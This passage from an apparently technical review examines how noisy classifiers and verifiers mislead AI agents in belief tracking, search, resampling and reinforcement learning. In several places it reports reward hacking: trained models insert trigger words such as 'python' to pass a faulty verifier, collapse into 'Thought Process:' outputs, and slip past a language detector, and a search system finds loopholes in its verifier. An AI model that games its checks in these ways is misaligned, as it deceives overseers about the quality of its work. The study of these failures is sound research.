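This failure comes from discarding the uncertainty, not from correlated errors, and independent updating avoids it. After one blind crossing, independent updating gives a 36% probability that the car has run a red light, and the agent learns to face the intersection and wait for green. After two blind crossings the probability is 59%, which is about right if the light has had time to change in between. The independence assumption causes little trouble here because each crossing is a new chance to run a red light, whereas in the kitchen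 example every step in the foyer repeats the same chance.

When an agent behaves badly under a noisy classifier, its designer has to find out which mistake is responsible, because replacing hard labels with probabilities fixes the traffic-light agent but breaks the kitchen agent.

### When the tracking method mattered less

All three methods learned an effective policy for colour matching, although only the history model tracked the task state accurately in episodes where the car acted at random. The classifier was least certain when the car was near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar. A car acting at random spends time around that distance, but a trained car can drive closer until the classification is clear.

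The agent could easily avoid the classifier's weak spot, and it learned to do so from true rewards during training. The kitchen robot could also have resolved its uncertainty by opening the door, but its inflated belief gave it no reason to. The car's belief did not give it a similar incentive to stay near the boundary.

The results on random behaviour come from a separate test on 100 fixed episodes per task. Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability it gave to the true task state, and the history model scored best on every task. They also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained for the task, as the classifier for the traffic light task. They gave it an image of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the car. With either of the first two tracking methods, it was nearly as accurate as the classifier trained on true labels. They measured only the accuracy of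 the belief in this test and did not train a policy.

The GPT-4o result makes the problem more pressing for designers who use general-purpose models. Such a model can label a new task straight away, but only the two simpler methods can use those labels. The history model needs separate training for each reward machine.

### What the consistency result covers

Li and colleagues also compare the methods in theory. They call a method consistent if some ideal classifier would let it produce the correct belief after every possible history. All three methods are consistent when the agent can see the complete state of the world, because the ideal classifier can return the true events. Only the history model is consistent when part of the world is hidden.

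The counterexample to independent updating uses a world that is permanently in condition A or condition B, with equal probability. At each step, the agent sees either a blank or a signal that reveals the condition, each with probability one half. The machine moves from "not yet" to "happened" when the event "the world is in condition A" occurs.

Suppose the agent sees a blank and then the signal for B. The correct belief in "happened" is 50% after the blank and zero after the signal, since the world was in condition B all along. Independent updating can't make this correction because it never revises what it concluded about earlier steps. It only moves probability along the machine's arrows, and no arrow leads out of "happened", so the belief stays at 50% or more whatever the classifier returns at the second step, even a perfect "no".

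Trusting each label fails in a simpler case, where the agent sees only blanks. The correct belief is then 50%, but this method always commits to one state.

The history model passes almost by definition, because its ideal version outputs the correct belief. The proof doesn't show that a network can learn to do this from a realistic amount of data.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a method works with an imperfect classifier. The mining robot can always see its position on the grid, and whether a dig yields gold depends only on that position. Gold mining therefore counts as fully visible, and the first two methods are consistent there. Both still fail, because the proof assumes a perfect classifier and the robot doesn't have one. Even small classifier errors can make the belief very wrong. If a classifier gives an empty cell a 1% chance of gold instead of zero, independent updating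 puts the chance that the robot has found gold at 63% after 100 digs in that cell.

### Counting linked events once

The simplest remedy is for the mining robot to update its belief only on the first dig in each cell. Li and colleagues used this rule in the 2022 experiments, where it was much more robust to classifier errors than either of the simpler methods. The 2024 gold-mining experiment also used it in place of the history model, so the good result on that task came from a rule that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. The evidence for learned history models comes from the other three tasks.

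The rule works because the designer knows which queries are linked. All digs in one cell have the same result, and digs in different cells are independent. If a vein of ore runs through two neighbouring cells, so that both contain gold or neither does, the rule still treats the cells as independent and puts the belief at 0.51 after one dig in each, when it should be 0.3.

The rule can also discard new events. In the traffic-light task, it would count only the first blind crossing of the intersection and leave the probability of having run a red light at 36% after the second, when the correct figure is about 59%. Returning to the same place creates a new chance of the event in this task but not in the other, and position alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

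No two camera images are exactly alike, so every one would count as a first visit. The designer would need a measure of which situations are similar enough to share an answer. The same problem arises when robots sort sonar readings into buckets. Li and colleagues conclude that the first-visit rule is hard to apply beyond small worlds with a limited number of distinct states.

A full model of the links would avoid these problems, but it generally needs a joint probability for every combination of what might have happened at each step so far, and the number of combinations grows too quickly. The kitchen is an exception, because three fixed facts account for all the links. A designer who recognised this could have the robot keep a belief about each chore and leave it at one in three until the robot looks inside.

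### Learning from whole histories

With a learned history model, the designer doesn't have to list the links. If the training episodes include many in which a robot waits in the foyer, the network can learn that waiting doesn't get the dishes washed. However, somebody has to record the true task state at every step of the training data, and the resulting model only works for the reward machine it was trained on.

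Rare events are a further difficulty, and the events that matter most for safety are often rare. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some changes of task state may hardly ever occur in the data, and that deploying the model could then "lead to poor outcomes". If an agent acting at random runs a red light in one episode out of a thousand, 2,000 episodes will contain about two examples.

Training on random behaviour creates another gap, because a trained policy takes the agent into situations that random behaviour seldom reaches. In the traffic-light and kitchen experiments, Li and colleagues avoided this by continuing to train the networks on data from the policy's own episodes, again with true labels. They did this to show that independent updating and label-trusting fail even with practically unlimited data. The extra training makes those failures more convincing, but it also means that the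 history model's success on these two tasks depended on a steady supply of true labels, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. Colour matching is the only one of the four tasks where a learned history model was used without this extra training, and the other methods succeeded there too.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) applies the idea of judging a whole history to safety monitoring. The monitor receives only the observations so far and must output a lower bound on how well the system is satisfying a rule about its behaviour over time. The bound must hold with a chosen probability, and in the stricter of two versions, that probability covers every moment of an episode jointly. The method sets its safety margin using complete episodes with recorded true states. Each episode counts as a single data point, so errors can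 be correlated within an episode without undermining the guarantee. However, the guarantee requires new episodes to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and a learning agent changes that distribution whenever its policy changes.

*RM-VLM* (2026) tracks a reward machine using labels from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It keeps the step-by-step update, using each event's true and false positive rates and a prior for which events occur together in each task state. This can correct a label that makes no sense alongside the others in the same image. It doesn't account for errors that repeat over time, because the error rates are fixed for each event. A mistake that persists through ten similar images therefore counts as ten separate readings.

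### Learning the task along with the policy

Later work has kept the independent update. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) addressed a harder problem, in which the agent isn't given the reward machine and must learn it from noisy labels while learning to act. Their method, Prob-IRM, samples possible sequences of true events from the noisy labels and searches for a simple machine that explains most of these sequences. An extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), adds neural-network policies and a task with continuous movement.

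In Prob-IRM, the probability of an event at any step depends only on that event's sensor reading at that step, and the belief update treats each step as a new chance for the event to happen, even if the robot has stayed in the same place. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the consequence with an example. A robot enters a cell and its coffee sensor fires, which gives a 65% probability that it has reached a coffee machine. It then stays in the cell while the sensor keeps firing, and its belief rises to 88% and then 96%.

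They describe this as an overestimate, which is correct if the sensor repeats its error for as long as the robot stays put. But they specify only the sensor's two fixed error rates, here 1% each, without linking errors on successive readings. If the errors are independent, each reading in the same cell adds evidence about a fixed fact, so three detections should raise the belief above 99.9%. A detection followed by a non-detection should return the belief to its initial 1.9%, but the update leaves it at 65%. The method therefore gives repeated detections too much weight if errors persist, and gives both detections and non-detections too little weight if errors are independent.

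The design of the rewards makes an inflated belief more tempting. Li and colleagues trained their agents on true rewards. In Prob-IRM, the agent's reward at each step is the increase in its belief that it has completed the task, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed, plus bonuses for apparent progress. Leaving out the bonuses, these changes add up over an episode to the agent's final belief in success minus its final belief in failure. Anything that raises the belief in success therefore pays, including standing still in front of a faulty sensor. (Rewards that a classifier gets wrong raise wider problems, which come up again with training.)

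Despite this, Prob-IRM did well in most of the experiments. On a 12-by-9 office grid, with noise only in the sensor for the first event the task required, it matched agents given the correct reward machine from the start on the two simpler delivery tasks, even when one detection in five was wrong. A method that ignored noise when learning the machine did much worse. Longer tasks were harder. When one detection in five was wrong, agents learned to visit up to three locations in sequence, did less well with four, and mostly failed with five.

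Parac and colleagues conclude that the overestimate has "minimal practical impact". Their experiments give only weak support for this, because none included a tracker that accounts for correlated readings. The agents given the correct reward machine used the same belief update as Prob-IRM, so any harm from that update would have affected both groups of agents. In one test, an agent that accepted every label with a probability above 70% also performed well, but a 90% cutoff made learning impossible because no detection exceeded it.

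Two of their own experiments suggest that the effect isn't always small. When all three sensors relevant to a coffee delivery were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the agent with the correct machine. Parac and colleagues explain that small probabilities of having finished the task built up over the episode. An episode ends once the agent's belief that the task is over reaches 50%, so the build-up could end it before the robot had delivered anything. At a 0.5% probability per step, the belief would reach 50% after 139 steps, and an episode can last 500. The machine that Prob-IRM learned happened to slow the build-up.

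In the other experiment, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. Each classifier always gives the same answer for the same grid position, so its errors persist whenever the robot stays in a cell or returns to it. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the correct machine reached the best possible performance. Some of the classifiers were also fairly inaccurate, particularly the one for decorations. The researchers did not measure how much of the loss came from repeated errors and how much from the overall number of errors.

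## Searching for an option that the classifier accepts

The mining and kitchen robots repeatedly queried the classifier about the same few facts. An agent that searches instead queries it about many different options and keeps one that it accepts. The classifier's error rate over all options is a poor estimate of the chance that the kept option was wrongly accepted, because a false "yes" ends the search just as a true one does.

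### A hundred cheap, hazardous routes

Suppose a route planner takes the shortest route that its classifier labels "safe". A hundred hazardous routes are shorter than any safe one, and the classifier wrongly labels each of them "safe" 2% of the time. If its errors on different routes are independent, the classifier rejects all hundred with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The planner therefore picks a hazardous route 87% of the time. With ten such routes the figure would be 18%, and with two hundred it would be 98%.

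The classifier still correctly classifies 98% of hazardous routes. The planner does so badly because it considers the hazardous routes first and has a hundred chances to find one that the classifier wrongly accepts. If the safe routes were the cheapest, it would rarely reach the hazardous ones.

The designer might require three "safe" labels for each route. If the classifier errs independently each time, a hazardous route passes with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and the planner's risk over all hundred routes falls to about 0.08%. Requiring only a majority of the three labels would leave the risk at 11%. If the classifier instead repeats its errors, a hazardous route that passes the first query also passes the other two, and the risk stays at 87%.

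So far, the classifier's errors on different routes have been independent. A shadow on an aerial photograph might hide a washed-out bridge on one route without affecting the others. But suppose all hundred routes cross the same frozen lake, and the classifier mislabels every route if it misjudges the ice. With this shared source of error, the planner picks a hazardous route only 2% of the time.

| Errors across routes | One check per route | Three checks, independent errors | Three checks, persistent errors |
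|---|---|---|---|
| Each route has its own error | 87% | 0.08% | 87% |
| Ten groups of ten routes, one error per group | 18% | 0.008% | 18% |
| One error covers all routes | 2% | 0.0008% | 2% |

Rechecking a route is useless when the errors on repeated checks are correlated, but correlation between errors on different routes makes failure rarer, because fewer maps contain a mistake that the search could find. With one check per route, the classifier mislabels an average of two hazardous routes per map in every row of the table. If the errors are independent, most maps contain at least one mislabelled route, whereas if they are shared, one map in fifty contains a hundred and the rest contain none. Shared errors therefore make failure less likely for a single robot, but if a fleet uses one of the bad maps, all of its robots would go onto the ice.

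The error correlation ρ describes only repeated checks of one option. To measure correlation across options, a designer can take pairs of different hazardous routes from the same map and count how often both pass. Both would pass in 0.04% of pairs if the errors were independent, and in 2% if they were fully shared.

A designer who can't measure this can still get an upper limit by adding the separate probabilities, as with tracked events. With a hundred hazardous routes, the false positive rate per route must be below 0.01% to guarantee a risk below 1%.

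### Resampling until a verifier accepts

Language-model systems often search by resampling, which means generating fresh candidates until a verifier accepts one. The candidates arrive in random order, so bad ones don't automatically come first. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the accuracy of the accepted candidate. If a share g of candidates is correct, it is

g(1 − b) ÷ [g(1 − b) + a(1 − g)]

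Suppose 5% of candidates are correct, and the classifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 50 correct and about 47 wrong, so an accepted candidate is correct 51% of the time. The agent needs about ten attempts on average to find a candidate that the classifier accepts, but a longer search doesn't make that candidate more likely to be correct.

With three independent checks, only about one wrong candidate in 8,000 would pass, and the accuracy would be 99.8%. With persistent errors, it stays at 51%. At 99.8%, acting is worthwhile even if a mistake loses 400 times what a success gains, while at 51% it is barely worthwhile when the loss equals the gain. Partial persistence also limits the benefit of repeated checks. If one wrong candidate in a hundred always passes and the other false positives are transient, three checks give an accuracy of 84%,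 and further checks add almost nothing.

Correlation across candidates has the same effect as correlation across routes. Suppose the verifier accepts every wrong candidate on 5% of tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its overall false positive rate is still 5%. On the other 95% of tasks, the agent keeps sampling until it finds a correct candidate, so its overall accuracy is 95% instead of 51%.

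Real verifiers seem to fall between these cases. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) ran 80,403 programs from a programming contest dataset against the contest's public tests. The tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. Iyengar's formula allows for such differences between tasks but assumes that candidates within a task are independent. It therefore does not account for near-duplicate answers, which Iyengar warns could bias the results, especially in large searches.

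A false positive rate of 5% is also optimistic for many verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language model, checking answers to the MATH-500 set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If an agent resampled from candidates that are 5% correct until this verifier accepted one, the accepted answer would be correct only 12% of the time. With a stricter verifier in the same survey, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, that figure would be 62%. False negatives do less harm in a search because the agent can generate another candidate. However, the stricter verifier was tested on artificially corrupted answers, and natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

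In Iyengar's data, each check called one of eight language-model judges at random, and an answer was accepted if most checks approved it. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. Final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting usually accepted them too. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine checks cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system had 64 candidates to choose from.

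### More attempts, worse answers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem. Language models wrote solutions to short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger hidden test suites determined which accepted programs were correct. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

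A program that passed the tests once would pass again if the same tests were rerun. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) makes this point about test suites in general and cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. If the weaker model's accepted programs are less accurate than the stronger model's first attempt, more sampling can't close the gap.

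They also found that the risk of a false positive rises as attempts accumulate, because easy problems leave the search early, leaving a larger share of hard ones. Llama's ability to solve any given problem doesn't change. In a simple model they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. In this model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones.

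With these numbers, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because 97% of the problems still unsolved by the third attempt are hard. If accepting a wrong program loses as much as accepting a correct one gains, the system should stop after two attempts. If it loses more than about five times as much, the system shouldn't try at all.

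The experiments support this calculation. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though computation carried no penalty. False positives increased much more slowly for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Their experiments cover only coding and models from 2024 or earlier, but the upper limit applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

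A verifier may accept a larger share of wrong programs when a better model writes them. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more likely to be correct, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. A false positive rate measured with one model may be much too low for its successor, so the designer should measure it again whenever the generator changes.

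### Correct answers that the system doesn't choose

Reports on repeated sampling often give coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage eventually exceeded 95% on sets of mathematics problems, but the accuracy of the chosen answers levelled off at around 100 samples, whether the choice was the most common answer or the one that a learned scorer rated highest.

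*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains the difference between generating a correct answer at least once and choosing it by vote. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With twenty samples, the chance that at least one is correct is about 99%, but a vote over many samples almost always picks the common wrong answer.

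Coverage therefore approaches the share of questions that the model can ever answer correctly, and the accuracy of voting approaches the share on which its most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured both on existing data. The small model Llama-3.2-1B answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times. Coverage reached 88%, but the most common answer was correct on only 45% of problems, and voting accuracy had levelled off by about 64 samples. On a set of school mathematics problems, a larger Llama model reached 100% coverage and 87% voting accuracy.

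The samples on each problem behaved almost exactly like independent draws, so the voting limit comes from the model's preference for particular answers, not from one sample influencing another. The 256 answers to a typical MATH-500 problem were about as varied as thirteen equally common answers would be. Bay and Yearick suggest spreading the answers out, for instance with a higher temperature or varied prompts, but they have not yet tested whether this raises the limit.

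The same gap appears in other tasks. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), four models had to find the right place to click on a screen. Taking the best of eight attempts would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points, but choosing the attempt nearest the centre of the largest cluster changed it by only −1.4 to +0.3 points.

Coverage is the accuracy the system could achieve with a perfect verifier. Bay and Yearick assume an accurate verifier when they recommend sampling without limit for coverage, and they note that an imperfect verifier imposes a separate limit. A designer who treats 88% coverage as achievable accuracy ignores the verifier errors that resampling tends to find.

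### High scores and guided search

Many classifiers return a score, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. If a hundred options are equally good and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by 2.5 on average. With ten options, it will be too high by 1.5. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) attributes to Smith and Winkler. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) traces it to the same mechanism as the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

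These calculations assume that the agent generates options without using the classifier's answers. Many search programs instead generate more options like the ones that scored well. If one option in a million exploits a flaw in the classifier, a thousand random options have a 0.1% chance of including it, but rising scores may lead a guided search straight to it.

This happened with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by repeatedly modifying programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it sometimes found loopholes in the verifier instead of genuine solutions. One weakness was a verifier that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Random testing might have put that verifier's error rate close to zero. For robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, accordingly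 treat a verifier's behavior under a deliberate search for its mistakes as a separate test from its agreement with human labels. (An agent can also learn to trigger such errors during training.)

Verifier errors also accumulate when a search builds a plan step by step. If a plan has 20 steps and the verifier has an independent 2% chance of passing a fatal flaw at each one, about a third of finished plans will contain such a flaw. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how errors that look harmless in a verifier of partial answers can build up into complete failure during generation.

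### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to run a different kind of check on the chosen option only. The route planner could send a drone along its chosen route, which would be too expensive to do for all hundred. If the drone misses 2% of hazards, independently of the classifier, the chance of driving a hazardous route falls from 87% to 1.7%. This only works if the planner stops when the drone finds a hazard, which happens 85% of the time. If the planner instead moves on to the next route each time the drone finds a hazard, the drone's check becomes part of the search and the risk rises to 3.9%, or to 98% with 10,000 hazardous routes. These figures would change if the drone's errors were correlated with the classifier's.

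Capping the number of options helps when later options are worse than earlier ones, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments. It helps the route planner less. If the planner may check only the five cheapest routes, all of which are hazardous, its risk of accepting a hazardous route falls to 10%, but the rest of the time it finds no route. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested a rule for stopping a search early. The rule limited the loss of accuracy on datasets where longer searches reduced it, but did not improve accuracy where longer searches kept helping.

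The right cap is also hard to choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as search increases: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from small searches can't generally predict results from large ones. Without further assumptions about the verifier, the same early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%.

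A safety margin requires the option to score well above the usual threshold. If the route classifier's scores have normally distributed errors, raising the threshold by about 1.7 standard deviations cuts the planner's risk from 87% to 1%. Keeping the risk at 1% with 10,000 hazardous routes would take about one more standard deviation. The margin therefore has to grow with the size of the search, but only slowly. A higher threshold also rejects more safe routes, which matters most when there are few alternatives. In one of Iyengar's tests, a software agent fixed 32.5% of reported bugs with a single attempt and no verifier. Requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, Iyengar's planner chose a strict threshold.

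Margins fail when the classifier gives hazardous options high scores. If one hazardous route in a thousand gets a perfect score, no threshold can reduce the planner's risk below 9.5%. Iyengar found a related problem with choosing the answer that has the highest combined score from many verifiers. This method was right 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, where it did worse than a single judge.

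Some methods make the margin depend on how familiar the option is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look unlike the typical ones. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving in searches where the ordinary method got worse. Too large a penalty would exclude better answers that are only slightly unusual. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) gives a robot's motion planner a margin based on an upper bound on the robot's perception error. The bound holds with high probability, but only near the training data, so the margin doesn't guarantee protection on a route that leads away from that data.

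Finally, the agent can refuse to act when its options are poor. With the verifier that accepts all correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted candidate is correct 95% of the time if half of all candidates are correct, 51% if one in twenty is, and 17% if one in a hundred is. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI-driven discovery, concludes that checking effort should increase as new valid candidates become rarer.

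An agent can estimate what fraction of its candidates are correct from the fraction the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts nearly all correct candidates and 5% of incorrect ones. If 5% of the candidates are correct, it should accept nearly 10% overall. If it accepts only 5%, false positives account for all of the acceptances and the agent should probably stop. Telling these two cases apart takes a couple of hundred candidates and an accurate false positive rate for the task at hand. The method also fails when errors are shared across candidates. If the verifier accepts every candidate on a task, for example, the agent concludes that the task is easy.

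## Training an agent on the classifier's verdicts

Training changes the program that generates the candidates, whereas a search leaves it unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve language models at mathematics and coding, uses the verifier's verdict as the reward, so the reward itself can be wrong. The mining and kitchen robots, by contrast, trained on true rewards, and their mistakes came from their beliefs.

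In each training step, the model writes several responses, perhaps eight, to one question. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The training program calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The most widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

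### Errors that only slow learning

Suppose a share g of the responses to a question are correct, and the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then gets an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one gets a. The group's average is a + (1 − a − b)g, and subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

correct response: (1 − a − b) × (1 − g)

wrong response: −(1 − a − b) × g

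With a perfect verifier, the expected advantages would be 1 − g and −g. The errors therefore multiply every expected advantage by the same factor, 1 − a − b. If a is 0.2, b is 0.1 and half the responses are correct, the advantages are +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. The expected update keeps its direction but is 30% smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, but not which responses are reinforced.

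If a and b add up to 1, the factor is zero and the verdicts carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and training favours wrong responses.

A smaller factor slows learning because it shrinks the signal in each update but leaves the randomness about the same size. At a factor of 0.7, the program needs about twice as many responses to measure the direction equally well, and at 0.2 it needs about 25 times as many.

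Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this implies over a long training run. In their model, any positive factor eventually leads to perfect accuracy on questions that the policy can sometimes answer, so the errors affect "rate, not fate". But learning can be much slower. With no false negatives, the share of wrong responses late in training falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any constant rate of false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t, because most rejections are then mistakes and the few wrong responses barely stand out. Cutting wrong responses from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as much training, instead of about three times.

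Experiments on Python programming confirmed that accuracy rises when the factor is positive and falls when it is negative. But real training runs are finite, and a run with a positive factor can still end below clean training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that runs with a factor of 0.3 ended at 16.0% accuracy when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% for clean training.

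### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In the derivation, every wrong response had the same chance of passing. Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct response, and also any wrong response that contains the word "python". Out of 1,000 responses, 200 are correct, and eight of the 800 wrong ones contain the word. The false positive rate is 1%, there are no false negatives, and the factor is 0.99. But the same eight wrong responses pass every time and the other 792 never do, so training reinforces those eight as strongly as the correct ones. If the policy learns to put "python" in every response, the false positive rate rises to 100% and the factor falls to zero.

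Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two language models for up to 500 steps on fresh problems, with four responses per problem, then used the perfect verifier to score the models on 500 new problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

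| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
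| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, while a false positive tied to one word left it unable to do the task. The pattern was the same in repeat runs with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them and still solve the problem. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Both were slow to start but then improved.

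### What decides between delay, plateau and collapse

Training changed more of the response than the rewarded word itself. When the word was "Certainly", Qwen opened with it and then mostly reasoned as usual. When the word was "python", Qwen wrote something resembling a program, made up the program's output and gave that as the answer, which was rarely the right number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. The result is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

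| Phrase that always passes | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that tend to appear in good answers spread along with those answers. Soon every response passes, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops at a plateau. If a phrase tends to appear in bad answers and is common at the start, the policy gets plenty of reward for using it before learning the task, and performance collapses. With "reason step by", for example, OLMo ended up repeating its instructions. If such a phrase is rare at the start, correct responses usually become dominant first and the phrase dies out.

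The outcome depends on the policy as well as on the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so the faulty verifier had no effect on it. The same model collapsed under most versions of the rule that accepts nearly right answers, while the untuned models only plateaued.

For the same reason, the initial error rate poorly predicts the results of training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. Training with the one-sided verifier still gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

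How reliably a trigger works also affects training. When "python" passed 80% of the time, training was much slower, but Qwen recovered after about 100 steps of decline. When it passed half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect verifier. This is plausibly because a policy that always writes "python" can then earn a reward of only about 0.5 per response, while one that learns the task can earn more than 0.8. At 80%, the two strategies earn almost the same reward.

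Policies also learn to exploit triggers that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which a language-model judge tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### The evidence that training tolerates errors

Other experiments found far less damage. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed all the verdicts on a randomly chosen 40% of questions. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Here a and b are both 0.4, so the factor is 0.2, and the theory predicts slow progress in the right direction. When the verdicts on 50% of questions were reversed,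 which makes the factor zero, training failed.

The result is less impressive next to another experiment by the same researchers, which rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, so most of the improvement needed no information about correctness, and the model probably had the ability already. Training on clean verdicts raised the peak 5.6 points above that, and training on verdicts with 40% reversed raised it 1.8 points. On this reading, the errors removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking answers, although comparing peak scores gives only a rough estimate.

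Weaker models tolerate fewer reward errors. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although a factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. The test may also overstate Qwen models' gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the surprising gains of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to MATH-500 problems in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily under correct rewards, while random or incorrect rewards made training unstable.

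Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on programming problems, with unit tests as the verifier. In their main experiment, they introduced errors by reversing the test results for all of a question's responses at once, and they redrew the errors each time the question came up again. Late in training, Qwen3 8B's average score stayed within 1 point of its score when trained without added errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

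In this experiment, the errors on different responses to the same question were perfectly correlated, but this made little difference. Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability 0.2, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, as the formula predicts. The formula holds even when errors on different responses are correlated, as long as responses of the same quality have the same chance of an error.

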